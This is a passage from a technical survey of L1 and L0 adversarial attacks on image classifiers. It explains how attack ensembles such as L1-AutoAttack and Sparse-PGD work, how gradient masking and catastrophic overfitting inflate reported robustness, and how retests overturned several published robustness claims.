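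The L1 figures also varied widely with network size. The 81.18% came from an 18-layer network, and the same training on a 50-layer network gave 64.56%. When Kim and colleagues left the contrastive loss out of the final training stage, the larger network scored higher, with 79.22% against 56.07% for the smaller one.

Xu and Yang's figure has no such internal contradiction, but a later revision of their paper shows how much it depended on the attack. The revision adds a test with SLIDE, which reduced a newly trained version of the model to 27.82% accuracy, compared with 59.85% under 50-step PGD. Xu and Yang's model scored 1.65 points higher than TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, under PGD, but the two were level under SLIDE.

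### The four members of the ensemble

Croce and Hein built L1-AutoAttack on the plan of the original AutoAttack, with every setting fixed in advance:

| Member | Type | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD with cross-entropy loss | white-box | 5 runs of 100 iterations |
| L1-APGD with targeted loss | white-box | 5 runs of 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | white-box, minimum-norm | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
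| L1-Square | black-box | 5,000 queries |

The cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true class. Raising the loss lowers p, regardless of which other class gains probability. The gradient of the loss can vanish, as it did under defensive distillation.

The targeted loss aims at one wrong class at a time. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, give it as

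−(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2),

where z_y is the true class's logit, z_t is the target's, and z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. The loss rises above zero when the target overtakes the true class. Suppose the four largest logits are 6, 4, 2 and 1, and the true class leads. For the class in second place, the loss is −2/4.5, or −0.44. Like AutoAttack's untargeted version, this loss does not depend on the scale of the logits.

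The targeted loss uses the fourth logit so that it doesn't become constant when the target is the class in third place. AutoAttack's untargeted loss divides by z₁ − z₃. If the targeted loss did the same, aiming at the third-place class would give −(6 − 2)/(6 − 2) = −1. The loss would also be −1 for any other logits in that order, so the attack would have no gradient to follow.

Croce and Hein introduced FAB in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). It treats the network as linear near the current image and uses the gradient to estimate the closest point where the target class would score the same as the true class. It moves towards that point, with each step biased towards the original image. Whenever it crosses the boundary, it tries to shrink the change. With ten classes, nine runs cover every wrong label, and an image counts as broken if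 the smallest change found is within ε.

### Why L1-Square triples its proposals

L1-Square is a random search, like Sparse-RS, but it spends an L1 budget in square patches:

1. Choose two square windows at random positions in the picture.
2. Erase the current change in the second window. Blend a new pattern with a random sign into the first window, and scale it to use the budget from both windows plus a share of any left over.
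3. Multiply the whole change by three, then project it exactly onto the L1 ball and the image box together.
4. Query the model, and keep the new picture if the true class's lead over the best other class has shrunk.

The windows get smaller as the search goes on. The L2 version of Square Attack has no step 3. It puts each proposal on the surface of the ball and clips it to the box. Croce and Hein found that this works poorly under L1.

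In a small example of what tripling does, the budget is ε = 1 and a proposal changes four values by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The first value can move by only 0.4 before it reaches the edge of the box, and the others can each move by 1.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Proposal, clipped to the box | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
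| Proposal, tripled | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Tripled, then projected exactly | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Clipping leaves a tenth of the budget unused and produces four small changes. An exact projection without tripling would give the same result, because the clipped change already fits the budget. The tripled change far exceeds the budget, so the projection subtracts 0.3 from every value. This removes the two smallest changes and moves their share of the budget to the second value. The result is sparser and uses the whole budget.

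Croce and Hein compared L1-Square with two other black-box attacks on twelve CIFAR-10 models at ε = 12: the Pointwise Attack, which had been used to test the multi-norm models, and an L1 version of ZO-ADMM, which minimizes the size of the change to the image. L1-Square reduced robust accuracy the most on all twelve models.

### The retest of the two claims

Croce and Hein could download Xu and Yang's model, but Kim and colleagues could not share theirs for privacy reasons. Croce and Hein therefore trained a replacement with the published code and settings. With the original evaluation code, its robust accuracy matched the reported figure, but it classified 81.9% of clean test images correctly, compared with the reported 91.34%.

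These are the robust accuracies on 1,000 test images at ε = 12:

| Attack | Kim and colleagues (retrained) | Xu and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 81.18% | 59.63% |
| Pointwise Attack | 54.9% | 57.0% |
| SLIDE, one run | 25.1% | 18.2% |
| L1-APGD, cross-entropy | 17.0% | 9.6% |
| L1-APGD, targeted loss | 16.9% | 9.3% |
| Targeted FAB | 22.2% | 17.7% |
| L1-Square | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| L1-AutoAttack | 15.1% | 7.6% |

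One run of an existing attack, SLIDE, at its default settings was enough to refute each claim. Any tester could have done this in 2020. L1-Square also reduced both models' accuracy to below 40% without using gradients.

The exact figure for Kim and colleagues' model is somewhat uncertain because the model was retrained, and the original network might have done better. But the original's clean accuracy was only about 9 points higher. Even if it had still classified all those extra images correctly under attack, its robust accuracy would have been about 25%, far below the reported 81%.

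These models do not appear to have masked gradients. On both, white-box attacks did much better than black-box ones, as expected when gradients are useful. The original L1 attacks were poor at finding adversarial changes that other gradient attacks found easily.

The new accuracies are close to those of other L∞-trained networks. Two more such networks in the same retest had accuracies of 4.9% and 8.3%, while three networks trained against L2 attacks had between 24.0% and 31.0%. Xu and Yang's model shows no benefit from contrastive training. The retrained model's 15.1% may reflect a small benefit, but the networks also differ in architecture and training data.

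### A network that hides its gradients

Hidden gradients were the whole point of another model in the retest. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced a network's usual activation function, the simple operation that each layer applies to its outputs. Theirs keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. (This k has nothing to do with the L0 budget.)

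Suppose a layer's two largest outputs are 2.00 and 1.99, and the next layer multiplies the first by 3 and the second by −3. With k = 1, the layer keeps only the first output, so the result is 6.00. The gradient for the second output is zero because a small enough change to it has no effect. But if an attacker raises it by 0.02, to 2.01, the layer keeps it instead of the first, and the result becomes −6.03, a change of sign that the zero gradient doesn't reveal.

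A real network has thousands of such thresholds. Tramèr and colleagues moved an image along a random direction, by no more than 0.1%, and measured the gap between the two highest scores. The gap stayed nearly flat, jumped to a new level, and stayed flat again. A gradient describes the slope only within one of these small plateaus.

Xiao and colleagues made no L1 claim. They reported robustness to L∞ attacks, which they had tested with gradient attacks and by transferring adversarial pictures from a separately trained network. *Beware the Black-Box*, a 2020 study of recent defenses, calls this transfer test weak and notes that the attacker in it could not query the defended model. Croce and Hein used the released network to see how well L1 attacks cope with masked gradients. The results at ε = 12 were:

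| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.4% |
| Targeted FAB | 78.6% |
| ALMA | 75.0% |
| B&B | 59.3% |
| Pointwise Attack | 36.2% |
| EAD | 34.4% |
| L1-APGD, both losses | 27.2% |
| SLIDE, ten runs | 22.5% |
| L1-Square | 20.2% |
| L1-AutoAttack | 16.9% |

Testing with ALMA alone would have given 75.0% for a network whose true L1 robust accuracy is at most 16.9%. FAB's estimate was even higher, probably because FAB relies on the local slope to locate the boundary between classes. B&B had been the strongest older attack on the multi-norm models, but its estimate for this network was more than 42 points too high.

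SLIDE beat L1-APGD here, although L1-APGD was clearly better on the other models. Much of SLIDE's success came from restarts, which lowered accuracy from 33.3% after one run to 22.5% after ten, the largest drop for any of the twelve models. This fits an observation by Tramèr and colleagues, who ran PGD for 400 steps on a network of this type and saw that it seemed to find adversarial examples by chance, without steadily raising the loss. On such a network, a gradient attack with many restarts works partly as a random search.

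Of the 1,000 test images, the two versions of L1-APGD left 272 correctly classified, and the full ensemble left 169. FAB broke only 8 images in total, so L1-Square, the black-box attack, must have broken at least 95 of the 103 additional images that the ensemble broke. The white-box attacks broke 33 images that L1-Square missed.

The true robust accuracy is probably even lower than 16.9%. Under L∞, Tramèr and colleagues attacked two networks of this type, with reported robust accuracies of 13.1% and 50.0%. At each of 100 steps, they used 20,000 random perturbations of the image to estimate the direction in which the loss increased across an area wider than one plateau. This attack reduced robust accuracy to 0% and 0.16%. The second network had gone through adversarial training, so the new activation function had destroyed the robustness that such training normally gives. A similar adaptive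 attack under L1 might succeed on many of the 169 images that withstood the ensemble.

### How far to trust L1-AutoAttack

Croce and Hein checked the ensemble on all twelve models by comparing it with the union of five attacks it does not contain: EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, B&B and the Pointwise Attack. An image counted as broken if any of the five succeeded in any run. The union had more than twice the ensemble's computing budget.

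At ε = 12, the ensemble left lower robust accuracy on seven models, the same on one, and higher on four, by 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 points. One of those four was a model that Croce and Hein had trained against L1-APGD, on which B&B alone was slightly stronger than the ensemble. At ε = 8, the ensemble never left higher robust accuracy. On four models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it left lower robust accuracy on two and higher on two, by 0.2 points each time.

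The ensemble trailed the five attacks by the most on Xu and Yang's model, where it left 7.6% accuracy and they left 6.9%. Its figure is therefore too high, but not by enough to change the verdict on the original claim. No single older attack was as dependable. According to Croce and Hein, each gave a figure more than 10 points above the ensemble's on at least one model.

The two versions of L1-APGD account for most of the ensemble's strength. Adding FAB and L1-Square lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points on eleven of the models, though it lowered it by 10.3 points on the k-winners-take-all network.

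Melis and colleagues found the same pattern in an ablation study that switched parts of AutoAttack on and off, though it covered L∞ and L2, not L1. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, FAB and Square Attack together raised the success rate by at most 0.2 points. On one of these models, the two attacks increased the number of forward and backward passes per image from 1,440 to 6,683. On a fourth model, which relies on hidden gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate by about 10 points, while FAB did not raise it. Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is not worthwhile for models without hidden gradients.

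A tester may not know in advance whether a model masks its gradients. Xiao and colleagues said that their activation function would disrupt the gradient, but masking can also be accidental, in which case the black-box attack may reveal it. FAB is easier to omit than the black-box attack, at least on this evidence, because it added almost nothing on either kind of model.

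## L1 adversarial training that resists mainly its own attack

Kim and colleagues, like Xu and Yang, trained their networks against L∞ attacks and hoped the robustness would carry over to L1. The more direct alternative, training on L1 attacks, has repeatedly produced CIFAR-10 networks that withstand the attack used in training but fail against a stronger one.

Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that minimize

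Σ loss(f_θ(x + A(x, θ)), y),

where the sum runs over the training images x with their labels y, and A is the attack. Designers want a low loss under the worst allowed change, which A only approximates. A network can lower this sum by becoming robust. It can also lower it by acquiring gradients that lead A to harmless changes, and the training loss does not distinguish between the two.

### Thresholds that hide the gradient on MNIST

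Tramèr and Boneh found this kind of gradient masking on MNIST in 2019. They trained networks on L∞ attacks (ε = 0.3), L2 attacks (ε = 2) and L1 attacks (ε = 10), separately and together, and tested each network on 1,000 images. Their L1 tests used two gradient attacks, SLIDE and EAD, and the Pointwise Attack, which needs only the final label. These are the robust accuracies at ε = 10:

| Attacks used in training | SLIDE | Pointwise Attack | All three L1 attacks |
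|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 72.1% | 12.4% |
| L∞ | 66.9% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| L1 | 78.6% | 91.6% | 78.5% |
| L∞, L1 and L2 ("avg") | 66.3% | 68.6% | 53.9% |
| L∞, L1 and L2 ("max") | 72.1% | 69.6% | 62.6% |

SLIDE is much stronger than the other attack against the ordinary network, which had no adversarial training, but much weaker against the L∞-trained network. A tester who ran only SLIDE would have measured 66.9% robust accuracy for the L∞-trained network, even though it is slightly less robust to L1 changes than the ordinary one.

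The cause lies in the first layer. Almost all of its filters have very small weights, but three have one large weight each and work as thresholds. In a well-known L∞-trained network by Madry and colleagues, one of these filters computes roughly max(0, 1.34·(x − 0.3)) for a pixel value x:

| Pixel value | Filter output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.34 |
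| 1 (white) | 0.94 | 1.34 |

Most MNIST pixels are black. An L∞ attacker with ε = 0.3 can't raise a black pixel above 0.3, so the filter stays off there. An L1 attacker with ε = 10 can turn ten black pixels fully white, which switches the filter on at each one. But the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so it gives almost no information about which ten to choose. The Pointwise Attack doesn't need the gradient, because it starts from noise that already contains fully white pixels. The filter's thresholding may also explain why an L∞-trained MNIST network had 60% robust accuracy under PGD₀ but 0% under CornerSearch.

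The two networks trained on all three norms also learned thresholds, which protected them against the L∞ attacks. Including L1 attacks in the training did not remove the thresholds, because those attacks followed gradients and the thresholds blocked them too. On these networks, SLIDE and the Pointwise Attack leave similar accuracies but succeed on different images. The three L1 attacks together leave the "max" network with 62.6% accuracy, 7 points less than the Pointwise Attack alone. For the L1-trained network, combining the attacks lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points. Across all three norms, the "max" network classified 52.4% of the images correctly under every attack, and the "avg" network 49.9%.

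Training on L1 attacks alone seems to have given real robustness on MNIST, but the training objective did not guarantee this. Tramèr and Boneh found that the L∞-trained network had a lower training loss against L1 and L2 gradient attacks than the networks trained on those attacks. The L1-trained network therefore did worse on its own objective than the L∞-trained network, although it resisted other attacks better. More thorough optimization might have produced the L∞-trained network's thresholds instead. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks, which would take a lot of computation, or extending certified defenses to several norms.

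### The opposite pattern on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, training on L1 attacks alone tends to fail, and Croce and Hein cite two cases. Maini and colleagues trained a network on their L1 version of PGD and found severe gradient masking, with true robust accuracy below 8% at ε = 12. Xu and Yang's network, which was trained without L1 attacks, had about the same robust accuracy under L1-AutoAttack. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, trained another network on L1 PGD. The B&B attack, which follows the boundary between classes, reduced that network's robust accuracy to less than half of its value under L1 PGD.

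Both groups got their best L1 robustness by training on several norms at once. Maini and colleagues' MSD network still has 46.5% robust accuracy under L1-AutoAttack, about six times that of their L1-only network. Adding L∞ and L2 attacks to the training seems to have helped against L1 on CIFAR-10, whereas on MNIST the L∞ attacks led to the masking. The datasets may differ because CIFAR-10 images have few pure black pixels, so a fixed threshold protects them less.

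Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on L1 attacks alone, and it held up in their tests. At ε = 2000/255 (about 7.84), its robust accuracy was 66.6% under both SLIDE and EAD, and 66.2% under those two and the Pointwise Attack combined. They had to change SLIDE because, when it moved a fixed share of values per step, the network overfitted to the attack and did not become robust in general. They instead picked the share at random for each attack, between 0.5% and 20% of the values. They also doubled the number of steps from 10 to 20 because the attack was too weak with 10. Their tests predate L1-APGD, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

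### A collapse during training

Croce and Hein observed this failure while training a CIFAR-10 network for 30 epochs, or passes through the training set. They trained against 10-step SLIDE at ε = 12, with SLIDE's default of moving 1% of the values. During training, they measured robust accuracy with the same attack and with 100 iterations of L1-APGD, a gradient attack that adapts how many values it moves. At first the network resisted both. Around training iteration 4,000, its accuracy under L1-APGD dropped to nearly 0%, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high.

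The network had overfitted to the attack rather than to its training images, which is called catastrophic overfitting. It resisted SLIDE on both training and test images, and L1-APGD broke it on both. The two attacks also ran for different numbers of iterations, so SLIDE might have broken the network too if it had run for longer.

Researchers first described catastrophic overfitting in L∞ training with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) traces it to networks becoming highly non-linear near the training images, so that the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the loss one step away. Even a single filter can cause this. The paper proposes GradAlign, a training term that keeps the gradients at nearby points aligned. A ten-step attack recomputes the gradient at each step and should be less affected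 by this non-linearity, so the collapse under 10-step SLIDE is more surprising.

The collapse can also depend on chance. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which studies fast training under other norms, one method collapsed in one of three runs that differed only in their random seed. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a training method is safe. The paper also found that the gradient's concentration on a few values changes sharply as the collapse starts. This concentration may matter even more for L1 training, because L1 attacks choose the few values with the largest gradients.

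### Is the training attack too uniform or too sparse?

Croce and Hein hypothesize that standard L1 PGD produces adversarial examples with nearly the same sparsity every time, so the network never trains on the rest of the allowed set, but they say they have no final explanation. SLIDE changes 31 values per step, so ten steps from a clean image can change at most 310 of the 3,072 values, while the threat model allows changes to all of them.

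Their main test replaced SLIDE with 10-step L1-APGD. This attack started by updating 5% of the input values, or about 154, and adjusted that number after every step, so one run covered several levels of sparsity. The resulting network stayed robust to both SLIDE and 100-iteration L1-APGD throughout training. Tramèr and Boneh's success with random shares also fits the hypothesis, although they also doubled the number of steps.

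However, the collapse did not happen when Croce and Hein kept SLIDE but fixed the share at 5%, even though a fixed 5% should give as little variety as a fixed 1%. This suggests that uniform sparsity alone does not cause the collapse, and that the very sparse steps may matter more.

Final robust accuracy was around 50% with the 5% share, compared with 59.7% for L1-APGD training. Croce and Hein attribute the gap to a weaker training attack, because larger shares usually weaken SLIDE. But on their own L1-trained network, 100 iterations of SLIDE were slightly stronger with larger shares. Robust accuracy was 66.6% with a 1% share, 64.4% with 3% and 65.7% with 10%. The adaptive share may therefore have helped in some way other than strengthening the attack.

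In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against ℓ1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, Jiang and colleagues (2023) attribute the collapse to the sparse steps of coordinate descent, which change only the values with the largest gradients. They note that successful L1 changes need not be sparse. Their training method, Fast-EG-L1, uses Euclidean steps, which change every value in proportion to its gradient, and then projects the result onto the L1 ball.

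Suppose an image has four black pixels and the budget is ε = 1. SLIDE moves the top two values by a total of 1. The Euclidean step has length 2.

| Gradient | Change by SLIDE | Change by Euclidean step and projection |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2.3, 2.1, 1.9, 1.7) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |

SLIDE makes the same change whether one gradient dominates or the gradients are similar. The Euclidean step concentrates the budget in the first case and spreads it in the second, so training with it exposes the network to both sparse and spread-out changes.

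Jiang and colleagues tested this idea by training networks on several datasets, and Fast-EG-L1 gave the best and most stable L1 robustness among methods that use similar compute. This result supports their explanation but does not rule out Croce and Hein's, because Euclidean steps make the changes both denser and more varied. A cleaner test would be to train several networks with fixed shares between 1% and 20%, and others with random shares that have the same averages, using several seeds for each.

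Later measurements confirm that sparsity depends on both the attack and the norm. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) compared L1-APGD with a different gradient method under an almost identical norm, p = 1.01. They set each budget so that the attack cut the network's accuracy to a third of its clean value. On most networks, L1-APGD changed more pixels than the other method. Adversarial training on norms between p = 1 and p = 2 generally made successful attacks less sparse, and for p near 1 these attacks had to change almost the whole image. A tester who uses only very sparse attacks could therefore miss most of the changes that still fool such a network. Duhme and colleagues did not look for catastrophic overfitting, so their results do not show which of the two explanations is correct.

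### The network trained on L1-APGD

Croce and Hein trained their final network, an 18-layer model, for 100 epochs on 10-step L1-APGD at ε = 12. It classifies 87.1% of clean images correctly. Its robust accuracy under L1-AutoAttack is 60.3% on 1,000 test images, over 8 points higher than that of MNG-AC, the best of the multi-norm models. Accuracy was much higher under black-box attacks, at 71.8% for L1-Square and 79.7% for the Pointwise Attack, so there is no sign of the masking seen on MNIST.

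L1-AutoAttack relies heavily on L1-APGD, the attack used to train this network, so the 60.3% robust accuracy should be checked with other attacks. Croce and Hein tested five attacks from outside the ensemble and measured 59.9% under B&B alone and 59.7% under all five combined. They interpret the 0.6-point difference as slight overfitting to L1-APGD.

That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference is six images, which is significant at the 5% level under McNemar's exact test only if L1-AutoAttack broke no images that the five attacks missed. Xu and Yang's network, which was not trained on L1-APGD, showed a gap of 0.7 points in the same direction. At ε = 8 the gap disappears, with 70.6% under both.

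The ranking of the attacks is weak evidence of the same effect. B&B never beat L1-APGD on the three multi-norm models, but on this network it was stronger by 0.4 points. Any overfitting is far smaller than the collapse under SLIDE training.

This network also provides a test of whether L1 training protects only against concentrated changes. Shirian and colleagues attacked it at a budget of 4, with and without a cap on the change to any single value. L1-APGD succeeded on 8.65% of the correctly classified images without a cap and on 8.35% with a cap of 32/255, which forces it to spread the full budget over at least 32 values. If the network had learned to resist only very sparse changes, the capped attack should have done clearly better. On an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, even the loosest cap, 64/255, reduced L1-APGD's successes by more than 5%, as one would expect from a network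 that has learned to resist small changes spread over the whole image.

### Solutions that L1-APGD missed

Shirian and colleagues published the cap study in October 2026, and one of its results shows how much L1-APGD can miss even when the network has not trained against it. They attacked ViT-B/16, an ordinary ImageNet network of the transformer type, with a total budget of 20. Each attack ran for 100 steps without extra restarts. The success rates refer to the 800 of 1,000 images that the network classified correctly:

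| Attack | Cap per value | Fewest values that can use the full budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD | none | 20 | 63.50% |
| L1-APGD | 32/255 | 160 | 78.75% |
| L1-APGD | 4/255 | 1,275 | 67.25% |
| SLIDE | none | 20 | 71.12% |
| FMN | none | 20 | 76.00% |
| FMN | 16/255 | 319 | 74.00% |

Every change that respects a cap is also allowed without one, so the best possible uncapped attack must succeed at least as often as any capped attack. But L1-APGD broke 30 more images with a cap of 4/255 than without a cap, and 122 more with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped run missed successful changes that it was allowed to make. Over all 1,000 images, uncapped L1-APGD would give a robust accuracy of 29.2%, while the true figure is at most 17.0%.

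FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, comes from Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. It adjusts its own budget as it goes:

1. Take a Euclidean step along the gradient of the loss.
2. If the current picture fools the network, shrink the budget. Otherwise, enlarge it.
3. Project the change onto the L1 ball for the new budget, keep the picture inside the image box, and repeat.

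On ViT-B/16, FMN's success rate was 12.5 points higher than that of L1-APGD without a cap. FMN's Euclidean steps may be part of the reason, since they do not fix in advance how many values the attack changes. Duhme and colleagues found that attacks on this type of network change a large share of the pixels even at p close to 1. L1-APGD narrows its steps as it runs, so it may have concentrated on too few values, which the cap would have prevented.

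More restarts recover some of the missed changes. Shirian and colleagues checked this on ResNet-50, another ordinary ImageNet network, with 700 correctly classified images and the same budget of 20. For each image, they kept the picture with the highest loss from up to five runs of L1-APGD:

| Runs | Success rate without a cap | Success rate with a cap of 64/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.71% | 92.71% |
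| 2 | 91.14% | 93.71% |
| 5 | 92.43% | 94.43% |

The gap shrank from 4 points to 2 but remained significant. The test was not repeated on ViT-B/16, where the gap was larger, and L1-AutoAttack was not run there. That ensemble includes ten runs of L1-APGD, so it would probably do better than the single run's 63.5%. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 4, L1-AutoAttack succeeded on 98.5% of the images, compared with 96.2% for one run of L1-APGD and 95.7% for FMN.

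A tester could also strengthen an ordinary L1 test by running L1-APGD at several caps and treating the runs as an ensemble. All the adversarial images would stay within the original threat model. On ResNet-50, a single run with a cap of 64/255 did slightly better than the best of five runs without a cap.

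## Adversarial training with PGD0 retested with Sparse-AutoAttack

Training on an L0 attack can fail in the same way as training on an L1 attack. In 2019, Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD₀, their L0 version of PGD, and reported that it resisted sparse attacks more than three times as well as their other networks. Zhong and Liu later trained new networks the same way. At k = 20, one of them had 56.0% robust accuracy under PGD₀ but 2.4% under Sparse-AutoAttack, a new attack ensemble.

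### How PGD₀ picks its pixels

PGD₀ moves every pixel and then undoes all but k of the changes:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and divide it by the sum of its absolute values.
2. Multiply the result by a step size η and add it to the current picture.
3. Clip every value to the image box.
4. Keep the k pixels with the largest gains and return all others to their original values.

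A pixel's gain is Σ(y − x)² − Σ(y − z)², where x is its original value, y its value after step 2, z its value after clipping, and the sums run over its colour channels. Choosing the pixels with the largest gains gives the allowed picture closest to the one from step 2.

Croce and Hein trained with η = 30000/255, or about 118. Spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this moves each value by 0.04 on average. In a four-pixel picture, η = 0.15 gives about the same average. Suppose k = 1 and the gradient is the same everywhere. The first iteration from the clean picture goes as follows:

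| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Proposed change | 0.023 | 0.069 | −0.046 | 0.012 |
| Gain | 0.0005 | 0.0048 | 0.0021 | 0.0001 |
| Change kept | 0 | 0.069 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in loss if the pixel went to the edge of the box | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The attack picks pixel 2, which has the steepest gradient but almost no room to move. Changing pixel 3 would raise the loss more than three times as much. At the next iteration, the attack adds a second step to pixel 2's first, which raises its gain to 0.018, while pixel 3 starts again from zero and its gain is still 0.002. PGD₀ therefore stays on pixel 2 however long it runs. A step four times as long would still select pixel 2. A much longer step would select pixel 3, because the gain would then depend more on how far each pixel can move.

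PGD₀ is fast, which matters in training. In Croce and Hein's tests at one budget, it took 0.19 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, while their black-box attack, CornerSearch, took 3.6 seconds. PGD₀ also works well on undefended networks. But on a CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 attacks, at k = 24, Croce and colleagues measured 68.7% robust error with PGD₀ and 85.7% with Sparse-RS, their black-box random search.

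### The robustness reported in 2019

Croce and Hein trained a network with eight convolutional layers on ten-step PGD₀ attacks at k = 20. It classified 82.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. They then attacked it at k = 10, along with three networks of the same design, on 500 images:

| Network | Pointwise Attack | SparseFool | PGD₀ | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.2% | 57.0% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
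| Trained against L∞ attacks | 28.6% | 57.6% | 22.6% | 10.8% |
| Trained against L2 attacks | 37.6% | 60.6% | 25.4% | 13.8% |
| Trained on PGD₀ | 64.2% | 63.8% | 54.8% | 46.0% |

SparseFool (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) treats the boundary between classes as flat and changes one value at a time, within the valid pixel range, until the image crosses that boundary.

The claim to test is the 46.0% in the last column. Croce and Hein also tested the model with CornerSearch, an attack they had not trained on, which lowered the figure by almost 9 points.

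Their MNIST network trained on PGD₀ had a robust accuracy at k = 15 of 74.6% under PGD₀, 63.6% under SparseFool, 55.8% under the Pointwise Attack and 39.8% under CornerSearch. PGD₀ was the weakest of the four attacks on this network, although it had been the strongest on the ordinary MNIST network. This is consistent with the network having learned to defeat one attack. Testing with PGD₀ alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least 34.8 points.

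### Separating the pixels from their colours

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024) introduced Sparse-PGD in a conference paper, *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, and Zhong and Liu describe it in more detail in a longer paper. PGD₀ uses the size of a pixel's change to determine whether to keep that change. Sparse-PGD separates the choice of pixels from the size of their changes by writing the overall change as δ = p·m. The value tensor p stores a proposed change for every pixel, including those the attack is not using. The mask m is 1 for the k pixels in use and 0 for the rest.

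A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so Sparse-PGD gives each pixel a score, m̃, that can change gradually:

1. Start with random values p and random scores m̃.
2. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores, build the picture x + p·m, and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the change δ.
3. Move the values in p by 0.25 each in the direction that raises the loss, and clip them so that x + p stays inside the image box.
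4. For each pixel, multiply g by the old value of p and by the slope of the sigmoid function at m̃. Scale the list of results to a fixed length and add it to the scores. On CIFAR-10 the length is 8.
5. Update the mask. If it has not changed for three iterations in a row and the picture still does not fool the network, draw new random scores.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the attack succeeds or runs out of iterations.

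The sigmoid, σ(m̃) = 1/(1 + e^(−m̃)), turns any score into a number between 0 and 1 without changing which scores are highest. It provides a gradient because the attack computes step 4 as if the mask were σ(m̃), ignoring the jump from 0 to 1.

Step 3 has two versions. The projected version uses the gradient g·m, which is zero outside the mask, so it updates only the k selected pixels. The unprojected version uses g·σ(m̃) and updates every pixel. Because σ(m̃) is always positive and step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient, the weighting does not change the size of the moves. Zhong and Liu describe the projected version as better at exploiting a good set of pixels and the unprojected version as better at exploring new ones.

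### One update of the mask

The same four-pixel picture shows how Sparse-PGD can move off the pixel where PGD₀ got stuck. Suppose k = 1 and the mask selects pixel 2, which is already fully white. The length in step 4 is a quarter of the square root of the number of pixels, so for four pixels it is 0.5.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed change p | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
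| Gradient g | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| g·p | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Score before | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Slope of the sigmoid | 0.249 | 0.240 | 0.244 | 0.250 |
| Gradient of the score | 0.075 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.063 |
| Step, scaled to length 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Score after | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Mask after | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The product g·p estimates how much each pixel's full proposed change would raise the loss, so pixel 3 gets the largest step and replaces pixel 2. If pixel 3 had not replaced pixel 2, it would have kept its higher score for the next iteration, whereas PGD₀ would have reset the pixel.

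The two gradients now lead to different pictures. With the projected gradient, the proposed change to pixel 3 is still −0.4, so the picture becomes (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4). With the unprojected gradient, step 3 has already moved that change to −0.5, so pixel 3 turns fully black.

Zhong and Liu measured how much each component adds by starting from PGD₀ without restarts and building up to the projected version of Sparse-PGD. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with Fast-EG-L1 at k = 20:

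| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD₀ without restarts | 49.4% |
| With values and mask separated | 58.0% |
| With continuous scores as well | 33.9% |
| With random reinitialization as well | 18.1% |

Separating the values from the mask weakened the attack until the scores that determine the mask could change gradually. Reinitialization then lowered accuracy by another 15.8 points. This helps because small changes in the scores usually leave their order, and therefore the mask, unchanged. The attack depends little on its settings. When Zhong and Liu varied the two step sizes by a factor of 16, one at a time, robust accuracy stayed between 18.1% and 21.0%. Varying the wait before reinitialization from one to ten iterations changed it by only 0.4 points.

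### The Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble

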